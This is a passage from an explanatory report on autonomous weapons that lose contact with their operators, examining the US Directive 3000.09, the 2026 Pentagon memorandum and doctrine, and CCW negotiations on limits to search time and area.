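Renewal is worth little if the operator learns nothing new before giving it. A message that the vehicle is working and in position contains no information about who else is nearby. She may have better sources on shore for large merchant ships, which broadcast their identity by radio signals that satellites collect. Submarines don't broadcast theirs, so for them she depends on what the vehicle has heard.

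A navy could also limit the vehicle to sensing until a person authorises force. Popular Science's *Australia’s stealthy military drone sub will be called Ghost Shark* noted early in the programme that limiting Ghost Shark to finding targets would avoid the question of a machine deciding to kill. Australia has since chosen mines and armed drones for the vehicle, which takes it beyond finding targets, but the navy could still require a person to approve each strike.

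The delay in getting approval matters more for some targets than for others. If the vehicle needs 45 minutes to rise, report, get an answer and dive, a submarine moving at 5 knots will have travelled about 7 km and may be out of hearing. An acoustic relay 10 km away could cut most of that delay, but the target might hear the request. A 45-minute delay would rarely matter against a ship in harbour.

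Sam Tangredi of the US Naval War College argues in Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert* that uncrewed systems will need to make lethal decisions in wartime without direct human input. This is his own view, not Navy policy. Submarine captains have long attacked without asking headquarters first, which supports his view. But a captain who is out of contact is still a person on the scene, who can look through a periscope, doubt the sonar operator's report and let a target go.

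### Are there fewer civilians under water?

Almost every large vessel under the sea belongs to a navy, so a weapon that attacks only submerged submarines avoids the problem a strike drone has in telling army lorries from civilian ones. This is a good argument for CAPTOR, at least in deep water during an open war between two navies.

The argument that underwater weapons put few civilians at risk is much weaker for weapons that attack ships, because civilians travel on the surface. Many of the straits that a navy would most want to mine are full of tankers and fishing boats. In 1984, mines in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Suez damaged more than a dozen merchant ships from countries that were not at war there.

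Identification is difficult even at depth. British crews hunting Argentine submarines in the Falklands War of 1982 attacked many false contacts, some of them probably whales. Russia, China, India and Vietnam have all operated *Kilo*-class submarines, so a weapon that correctly identifies the class may still be unable to distinguish one country's submarine from another's, and could attack the wrong one. A neutral submarine normally hides from everyone, so it does not broadcast its identity as merchant ships can.

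A mistake could also widen a war. Some submarines carry nuclear missiles, and a government that lost one might believe an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. It might struggle to find out who was responsible. When the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in 2010 with the loss of 46 sailors, investigators took nearly two months to conclude that a North Korean torpedo had hit it, and North Korea still denies this. If an uncrewed vehicle had fired the torpedo while out of contact, its own navy might not have known for days.

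## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

A weapon that operators cannot contact can only follow rules that people gave it before launch. The main US policy on those rules is Directive 3000.09, which also supplies the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons given at the start. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense replaced that version in January 2023.

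The directive applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of armed drones, guided missiles and armed vessels, but not to mines. CAPTOR fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive does not cover it because it is a mine. Any mines laid by an Orca would be exempt for the same reason. The directive therefore excludes the American weapons that can wait longest without supervision.

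### Judgement without constant control

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called the phrase deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a military uses the weapon.

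A person can exercise judgement hours before an attack. A commander who has studied a radar site for a week and fires a missile that cannot be called back may have used more judgement than an operator who approves a strike after three seconds of blurred video. The rule therefore does not require a working link to the weapon, and Just Security also reads it as not requiring constant control. But the word "appropriate" gives little help in deciding when a judgement is too old to rely on.

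### The limit on time and area

The directive requires testing, training and tactics to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon without a link cannot get that input, so it has to end the engagement.

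This rule works without a link because the weapon needs only a clock and a map. The clock is more reliable than the map, since an enemy who jams GPS may leave a drone unable to determine whether it is still inside its area.

The directive does not define "engagement", so it is unclear when the permitted time starts. If the engagement begins at launch, a long flight uses up that time. If it begins when the weapon finds a target, a drone could fly and search for hours before any limit applied.

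### When a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such clause, but the same limit follows from its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. A weapon that picked new targets after losing its link would not meet that definition.

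The Pentagon probably did not mean to relax the rule. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive was unchanged. But the old clause specified how engineers had to make the weapon behave, while the 2023 definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to attack.

That difference matters for weapons that can do more than their users allow. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether the drones attack. If a drone loses its link to the operator, its settings determine whether it holds fire.

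Other parts of the directive reduce this risk. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs senior approval, and commanders in the field may not use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without such approval. A unit whose drones keep losing their links because of jamming therefore cannot switch them to free search on its own authority.

### A drone two hours from its area

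Suppose a US force sends a drone against six mobile rocket launchers parked in a wood. The drone flies at 180 km/h. Its planners have set a search area of 10 km by 10 km around the wood and a deadline of 17:30. At 15:00, a reconnaissance aircraft confirms that the launchers are still there. The drone then loses its link when it is 360 km, or two hours, from the area.

| Event | Semi-autonomous drone | Autonomous drone |
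|---|---|---|
| The link fails at 15:00 | May fly on | May fly on |
| At 17:00, the six launchers are still in the wood | May attack | May attack |
| The six have left, but two others of the same model are in the area | Must not attack | May attack, if its instructions cover that model |
| A bus has stopped beside a launcher | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| The 17:30 deadline passes | Must stop, because it cannot ask for input | Must stop, because it cannot ask for input |

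The two versions differ only when the chosen launchers have left and others are in the area. The semi-autonomous drone must not attack the two new launchers, but software that recognises only the model cannot distinguish them from the original six. A launcher that drives at 40 km/h can travel 80 km in two hours, so the original six could be anywhere within about 20,100 km², of which the search area covers 0.5 per cent. If the wood is empty, a launcher elsewhere in the search area could easily belong to another unit. A careful planner would therefore let the drone attack only in the wood.

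For missiles that lock on after launch, the directive requires only tactics that "maximize the probability" of having just the chosen targets in view. It sets no minimum, so a planner could meet the requirement even if the best achievable probability is low, as it may be after two hours without updates.

The autonomous drone may attack two launchers that nobody knew were there and still be working as designed. The operator chose the area and the type of target, then left the drone to find one. For that reason, the directive would have required senior approval for this type of drone before development and again before it entered service.

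The bus is a problem for both versions. The directive requires people who authorise or operate a weapon to follow the law of war, and requires reviewers of an autonomous weapon to check that its design and planned use take account of risks to non-targets. Neither requirement obliges engineers to build a drone that can detect a bus. If the drone cannot, the commander has to judge before launch how likely civilians are to be near the wood at 17:00.

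### What the commander decides

The directive sets no maximum duration, distance or area. The commander who set a deadline of 17:30 and an area of 100 km² gave the drone a tight limit, but another commander could allow 12 hours and 10,000 km² under the same rule. The weapon must stay within what the commander and operator intended, so the rule restrains it less when their intentions are broader.

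A single time limit would not suit every weapon. Ten minutes may be too long for a drone searching a crowded street, while two hours may be acceptable for a missile aimed at a radar in an empty desert. The directive could still have required each commander to write down a time limit, an area and a maximum age for the target information. Commanders could then set limits to suit each mission, and investigators could check a strike against them afterwards.

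The commander also decides what the drone does once it has to stop. It could fly home, circle without attacking or crash somewhere empty. The directive requires the drone to end the engagement, but the weapon's design and the mission plan determine which of these it does.

### Testing and the operator's display

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Since the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure, a proper test of the drone in the example would include cutting its link well before it reached the target. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and check that later software changes have not weakened important safety features.

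Long missions are expensive to test. Suppose the Pentagon wanted 95 per cent confidence that a drone attacks a wrong target on fewer than 1 per cent of flights. If the flights are independent and testers see no errors, they need n flights, where

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

At 5.6 hours each, those flights would take almost 1,700 hours, and a major change to the software could mean repeating them. The directive encourages simulation, which is much cheaper, but a simulated scene contains only what its designers thought to include. The directive sets no minimum number of tests.

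Before the military fields an autonomous weapon, reviewers must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming would help drones launched later, but nobody could correct one already in flight without a communications link.

The directive requires a display that operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off and "transparent feedback on system status". A screen showing the drone's fuel, position and mode could meet the feedback requirement without any current information about the target. The display's stated purpose, to help operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, supports a stricter reading. But the directive does not require the screen to show how old the target information is.

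Projects may also fall short of the Pentagon's guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, as a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, including surveillance tools, and some were at an early stage, so it is weak evidence about compliance with the directive itself.

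### Senior review and its exemptions

Three officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon is reviewed again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check the limits on time and area, the test results and the legal review.

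Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels from sudden or massed attacks, by engaging equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

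The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not depend on range. A missile that flies 1,000 miles without a link is exempt on the same terms as one that flies ten, and LRASM would also be exempt if the Navy is right to call it semi-autonomous. The services must at least document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption.

The exemption for uncrewed vessels could become a problem on long missions. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, including when jamming makes the weapon fail. An uncrewed vessel far out at sea might carry a gun that shoots down drones, with a supervisor on shore. If jamming cuts the only link to the vessel, the supervisor cannot stop the gun, so it is doubtful that the weapon still meets the definition.

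A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The list does not include range, though doubling a drone's range might send the drone into a different environment.

In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the testing rules or the limit on time and area, so in principle a drone rushed into service would still have to stop when it reached its time limit.

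### The 2026 memorandum

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which made 3 September the deadline.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. There appears to be no public report of a new directive as of early December 2026, so any changes it made are not publicly known. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters for drones and robots that should begin work by October 2027. The article, dated 2 December, does not mention a revised directive, but it is about the new command and might not have mentioned one anyway. The Pentagon may also have issued the update without announcing it.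 The memorandum also provided for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

The memorandum could weaken or strengthen the directive. It criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and orders faster adoption of AI, which might lead the Pentagon to shorten the senior review. It also requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would rule out the drone in the example, because nobody could monitor or correct it during its last two hours. On a looser reading, engineers could meet the requirement by studying each strike afterwards and fixing the software.

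The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The naval drones that lost Starlink off Crimea show why a government might want this. However, the clause concerns AI systems, so a drone may meet the requirement and still depend on a company's satellites.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Two months before the memorandum, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the revision. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

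A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war.

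A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply may be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. It is harder to reconcile with the directive's exemptions for defensive weapons that select and engage targets under supervision, unless the Pentagon does not count their software as AI.

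Humans can monitor actions that AI initiates only while the communications link works. The doctrine expects AI to enable long-range precision strikes, the missions most likely to lose contact. A force that relied on human monitoring for such missions would still need a rule for what the weapon does after the monitoring stops.

### Should human judgement end at launch?

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it, so in his view a human is always in the loop. He says the directive has detailed rules for developing autonomous weapons but too little guidance for commanders who have to use them. To fill the gap, he proposes four pillars:

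- Certification: the services train and certify the people who plan for or use autonomous weapons.
- Authority: a trained staff's planning for a lawful attack supplies the human judgement needed for launch. Deveraux warns against keeping the power to launch at unnecessarily high levels.
- Restrictions: a checklist makes each unit set limits for its own mission, including on types of target.
- Accountability: units report and investigate unintended attacks and share what they learn, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

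This approach suits a drone that will be out of contact, because only decisions made before launch can affect it. The checklist could also set limits that the directive does not, such as an expiry time for target information.

But a good plan cannot show what has changed since it was made. The staff in the rocket-launcher example could be fully certified and complete every item on the checklist, and the bus could still arrive at 16:55. Deveraux is right that people make important decisions before launch, but calling this a human "always in the loop" makes the phrase much less useful. By that standard, a landmine has a human in the loop because somebody designed it and somebody chose where to put it, and the Pentagon's reply to Bloomberg would be true of any weapon.

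Others want supervision to continue after launch. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, partly because it insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues for legal limits in the annual defence bill.

A Senate committee had already drafted rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene in or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. It would also require adequate monitoring data for controllers and records of how the system selected targets. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so its members evidently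 did not see the rules as a ban.

The draft's effect depends on what it means to allow for supervision. If a weapon only needs a link and an abort command when it leaves the factory, the drone in the example meets the requirement. If the operator must be able to use them throughout the attack, the drone stops meeting it two hours from its area, and most weapons facing a capable jammer would fail it too. A compromise would be to require supervision wherever a link is practical and strict limits on time and area where it is not.

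The rules were not yet law in the autumn. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in July to protest the war with Iran. Negotiators were still working on a final version in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

Other critics want clearer categories. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If such software had proposed the six launchers and a hurried officer had approved them, the drone would still be semi-autonomous under the present directive. Like Deveraux, CSIS looks beyond the weapon's last moments, but it focuses on decisions that machines may already be making before launch.

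Just Security wants the Pentagon to explain how closely a "specific target group" must stay together. A time limit on the operator's selection would also help. In the example, a launcher at the centre of the search area could drive out of it in seven and a half minutes, so the selection might expire then unless somebody confirmed that the launchers were still there. The Pentagon would probably reject so short a limit, because it would rule out most long-range strikes on mobile targets when the operator has no link to the weapon. But it would hardly affect attacks on bridges or fixed radar stations.

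## International limits on duration and area

The Pentagon's directive applies only to American forces, and it lets each commander decide how long a weapon may search and how large an area it may cover. Governments have discussed whether international rules should restrict search time and area at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the mandate for these talks to 2013.

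### Why elapsed time matters in law

The law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator may not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. That is a legal problem because three of the attacker's main duties depend on the situation at the time of the attack.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on how to conduct attacks, whether an object is a military target depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time". A school that soldiers use as a barracks can be a lawful target and then regain its protection after they leave, so a weapon could recognise the school correctly and still attack it unlawfully.

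Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both can change during a long flight. Suppose a commander launches a missile at a bridge to stop an enemy column that should reach it in three hours. If the column speeds up and crosses before the missile arrives, destroying the bridge achieves much less, and civilians fleeing behind the column may now be on it.

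Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is the hardest to meet without a data link, because an operator who cannot see the target can learn little about it after launch. Even if someone near the target telephones her, she cannot stop the missile.

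A commander must take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon as well as when deciding whether to cancel an attack. A government could fairly argue that the law requires only what is feasible, and that the duty to cancel therefore doesn't require watching a missile through heavy jamming, which nobody can do. Theduty to take precautions in choosing the weapon would still apply. If either of two missiles would achieve the objective and the commander can recall only one of them, she needs a good reason to launch the other. If she has only the missile without a link, she can still choose a target and a time at which little is likely to change before it arrives.

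SIPRI (2021) treats when users must respect the rules and in relation to which locations as separate legal questions. The two are hard to separate for a weapon that searches for hours, because the longer it flies, the more places it can reach.

### What counts as one attack

These duties apply to each attack, so their effect depends heavily on how long one attack can last. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify their maximum duration.

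Suppose an uncrewed vessel with ten missiles patrols for 30 days and fires at whatever matches its instructions. If the whole patrol counts as one attack, a single assessment before departure covers up to ten strikes, some possibly as much as a month later. If each strike counts as an attack, a person has to make a judgement that covers each one.

The British campaign group Article 36 (2016) argues that the law requires human judgement and control over individual attacks. It warns that governments could stretch the meaning of "an attack" until that judgement becomes meaningless. A government that treated the 30-day patrol as a single attack could do this without openly rejecting the law.

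The ICRC's proposals respond to the same concern. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed a combination of:

- limits on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature
- limits on the duration, area and scale of use
- limits on the situations of use, for example to places where there are no civilians
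- requirements for human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation.

The ICRC's recommended limits largely follow the three kinds of control it had set out with SIPRI a year earlier. It says the limits on duration, area and scale should enable human judgement and control over a specific attack.

A commander's judgement depends on beliefs about a particular place and period. She may believe, for example, that a fuel depot is in use, that nobody lives nearby and that the road beside it is closed until six. If the weapon strikes after six, or strikes a depot in the next valley, her judgement no longer covers the attack. A time limit and a boundary confine the weapon to the period and place she assessed. By this reasoning, the weapon should operate only for as long as her beliefs remain reliable, which might be a day for a radar on an uninhabited island and a few minutes for a crossroads.

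Planners could restrict the Harpy to a short flight over empty desert, but nobody could supervise or deactivate a version without a data link. A strict reading of the ICRC's proposal would rule out that version, while a looser reading would accept tighter limits on duration and area in place of the link.

### The December 2025 text

The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent three years drafting what its mandate called "elements of an instrument". The word "instrument" can mean a binding treaty or a set of guidelines. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that the use of these weapons needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures that states should take to ensure this:

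- restrict the scale of the operation, including the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements
- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

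The draft contains no figures, so a state could meet the first measure with a limit of ten minutes or ten days. It also uses "should" for the steps states are to take, which is weaker than "must".

The "and/or" is especially important for long-range weapons because a Harpy without a link could satisfy that clause with a self-destruct timer. The draft is therefore less restrictive for weapons without links than a strict reading of the ICRC's proposal.

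Another clause in the December draft could be stricter in practice. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A commander who sends a weapon to search a city for 12 hours would struggle to predict what it will do near the end of the search. The clause could therefore rule out many long searches without setting a time limit, but governments could still disagree about how much a commander has to anticipate.

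### The late changes of September 2026

The experts kept revising the draft in 2026. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented changes to observers in January. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a further version from June, a draft report from July and a revised draft from 3 September.

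The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the chair's explanation of the last of these drafts. He had removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria said the removed paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and urged delegations not to dilute it further.

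Negotiators diluted it further the next night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on changes. The final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, lost its references to:

- design and development
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
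- international law beyond the law of armed conflict.

Removing the reference to predictability weakens the case for time limits, since a main reason to limit a search is that its results become harder to predict the longer it runs. Removing the reference to design and development also matters, because engineers have to build in a timer or a data link before a commander can use one.

According to Human Rights Watch, the report kept a description of autonomous weapons, restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and a statement that compliance requires human control and judgement. The organization's list of deletions from the report does not mention duration, area or the number of engagements.

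The lettering of the paragraph suggests that those limits survived. In December, the clause on mission parameters was item C in the list of measures, right after the limits on duration and area. On 3 September the chair said he had split one item of the list in two, which would push later items down a place. The next day, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate referred to mission parameters under item D. If negotiators had deleted the limits by then, that clause would probably have moved back up to C. In his 3 September remarks, the chair also described part of the same paragraph as close to the language of the group's 2023 report, which recommended limits on duration, geographical scope and scale.

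The final report therefore probably restricts duration and area in some form, but this evidence does not show the exact wording. Adding a phrase such as "where appropriate" would let a state decide that a mission needed no limit.

The report's description of an autonomous weapon also affects which long flights the limits cover. The chair recorded two understandings shortly before the report was adopted. A weapon counts if it can select and engage targets in the way described, whatever its designers intended. But, much like the Pentagon's directive, the text distinguishes a class of targets from a "specific group" that the attack's planners have identified.

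A missile that can attack only one chosen ship would therefore seem to fall outside the description, even if it flies for two hours without a link. The limits on duration would not apply to it, though the ordinary duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions would. A drone that can search for targets by itself would count even if its unit normally requires an operator to choose them, so the description could cover some of the strike drones used in Ukraine.

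### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report had no legal force, so the next decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years. Before it began on 16 November, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, or about 55 per cent. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

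Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report on WFTV. The proposal failed, and on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

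According to Anews, the new mandate lets the experts recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, so a treaty remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

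The conference's decision sets no binding limits on duration or area, but it gives governments two years to make the December draft's general wording more precise.

### Binding rules or national discretion

Austria argues for binding rules because separate national approaches could undermine the law. Without a common rule, one country might treat a 12-hour search as a single attack while another treats it as reckless. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparations for the conference, records the Austrian delegate warning that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not settle the outstanding issues. Campaigners add that armies are already fielding these weapons.

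Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use artificial intelligence and that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, which is possible. For example, a drone that breaks off its attack when it detects a bus would be safer for the passengers than an artillery shell. But outsiders would need test results to know whether the drone does this reliably, and armies rarely publish them.

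If each state decides what form control takes, there is also no common minimum. If the Molniya drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, as Ukrainian officials say, Russia could claim under its own approach that programming them before launch was sufficient control.

The United States is less opposed to limits than campaigners' criticism suggests. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and wanted flexibility over human judgement. On 3 September, however, the US delegate said that the draft dealt well with prohibitions and regulation, and that the remaining work was to state the law accurately for countries that have joined different treaties. The United States, for example, has not ratified Additional Protocol I. The Pentagon's directive already requires limits on time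 and area, though it gives no figures, so the December wording on duration would have added little to American commanders' obligations.

Türkiye, which also has not ratified the protocol, said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. This reading is reasonable, since the December draft does not demand constant control, and limits on duration and area are useful precisely because control has gaps. In the same statement, Türkiye said that these references create no standard beyond existing law and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. That position is harder to reconcile with effective limits, because it makes a limit on duration only advice, except where existing law already requires it.

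### One number for a city and an ocean

If governments did agree on binding limits, they could set a single figure, such as one hour or 100 km². This would be easy to understand, but the risk to civilians differs enormously between places. The table uses invented but plausible population densities. The density for open sea is based on one ship with a crew of 20 in every 1,000 km².

| Place | People per km² | People within 100 km² | Area containing 100 people |
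|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 km² |
| Farmland | 50 | 5,000 | 2 km² |
| Open sea | 0.02 | 2 | 5,000 km² |

A cap of 100 km² would let a weapon search among a million people in a city, yet at sea it could stop a missile from finding a warship that has moved a few kilometres. Limiting the area to 100 people would mean a square 100 m on each side in the city and about 71 km on each side at sea. These figures rely on average densities, and a single cruise ship could add several thousand people to the stretch of ocean shown as empty in the table.

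Time has the same problem. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive at a target at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The time until there is a chance p that at least one has arrived since the last look is

T = −ln(1 − p) ÷ λ

For a 5 per cent chance, this gives:

| Target beside | One civilian vehicle arrives every | Time until the chance reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A desert track | 100 hours | 5.1 hours |
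| A country road | 1 hour | 3 minutes |
| A city street | 1 minute | 3 seconds |

The longest time is 6,000 times the shortest. A one-hour cap would be needlessly strict in the desert and almost useless in the city. Real traffic is less regular than the formula assumes. A market or an evacuation can fill an empty road in minutes, so even the desert figure is only as reliable as the commander's knowledge of the road.

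A treaty would also have to specify when the time limit starts to run, which the Pentagon's directive does not. Suppose an aircraft photographs a target area two hours before a drone is launched, and the drone flies 5.6 hours to the area and searches for 30 minutes before striking. The strike comes half an hour after the search began, 6.1 hours after launch and 8.1 hours after the photograph. A one-hour limit would permit the strike if it ran from the start of the search, but not if it ran from the launch or the photograph.

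A time limit that starts at launch favours fast weapons. In one hour, a drone at 180 km/h can travel 180 km, while a missile at 480 knots can travel 889 km. A limit that starts when the search begins ignores the age of the target information. A limit that starts at the last confirmed view of the area comes closest to the legal concern, though a state would need to define what counts as a confirmed view.

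Forces could also get around a cap on each weapon by using more weapons. Ten drones limited to 100 km² each can together cover 1,000 km², and 100 single-use drones can make 100 attacks while each stays within a limit of one engagement. The December draft restricts the scale of the whole operation, which could prevent this if governments counted the drones together.

### Checking whether a force obeyed

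The CCW has no inspectors, so a limit would depend heavily on evidence that others can collect. Its mine protocol shows that a fixed time limit is possible. Since a 1996 amendment, anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must have a self-destruct mechanism, and no more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. They must also have a backup so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Testers can check a sample of mines against these figures.

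A search drone is harder to check because its time limit may be set in software. Inspectors could approve a drone with a one-hour limit, and its owner could change the limit to nine hours the next day. Physical limits are more dependable, since a drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes cannot search for an hour. But a drone's range depends on the same fuel or battery, so capping its endurance would also reduce the range that designers want.

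After a strike, the defending side may be able to work out part of what happened. Radar might show when a drone crossed the front and how long it circled, and the crater shows where it landed. If a treaty capped searching at one hour, a radar track of three hours' circling would be good evidence of a violation. The same track would not show a violation if only the attacker knew the limit, because the commander might have allowed four hours.

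Sealed records could make limits for individual missions easier to check. Before launch, the force's computer would turn the mission file, including its deadline and boundary, into a short code and send it to an independent body. The body would learn nothing about the mission at this stage. After a disputed strike, the force would hand over the file, and the body would calculate the code again. If anyone had altered the deadline, the codes would not match.

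This method cannot show that the drone loaded that file, and a government could refuse to hand the file over. A government could also register several files with different limits and later produce whichever suited it, unless the body accepted only one code for each numbered weapon. States that objected in Geneva to sharing source code would probably resist this method too.

### Fixed caps and limits for each mission

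Limits set for each mission fit the law better, because they can be based on what the commander knows about a particular place. They are also consistent with the December draft, which lists what to limit but does not set figures.

Their weakness is that the person who wants the attack to succeed also sets the limit. In the desert example, a commander can extend the limit from 5.1 hours to about 22 by accepting a 20 per cent chance of a civilian vehicle arriving instead of 5 per cent. She may have good military reasons, but a rule that always allows this restrains her very little. Officers under pressure may also copy the limits from the last mission without checking whether the area has changed.

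A fixed cap withstands that pressure, and everyone knows the rule in advance. But commanders may treat the cap as permission. If a treaty allowed one hour, some would use the full hour on a country road, where the chance that a civilian vehicle has arrived passes 5 per cent after three minutes.

Governments could set different maximum durations and areas for different surroundings and require commanders to choose tighter limits for each mission. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already takes surroundings into account by banning the use of air-dropped incendiary weapons against any military target within a "concentration of civilians", such as a town. It doesn't specify an area in square kilometres. A similar rule could prohibit autonomous searches in populated areas and allow longer ones at sea.

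This would probably be the most workable arrangement, but states would still have to agree on what counts as a populated area and how to treat a crowded strait. They would also need Russia's consent inside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines avoided a similar obstacle by negotiating their 1997 treaty outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several European countries that border Russia have since left. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain the states that join it, including buyers of loitering munitions, but the countries developing many of the longest-range weapons might not join.
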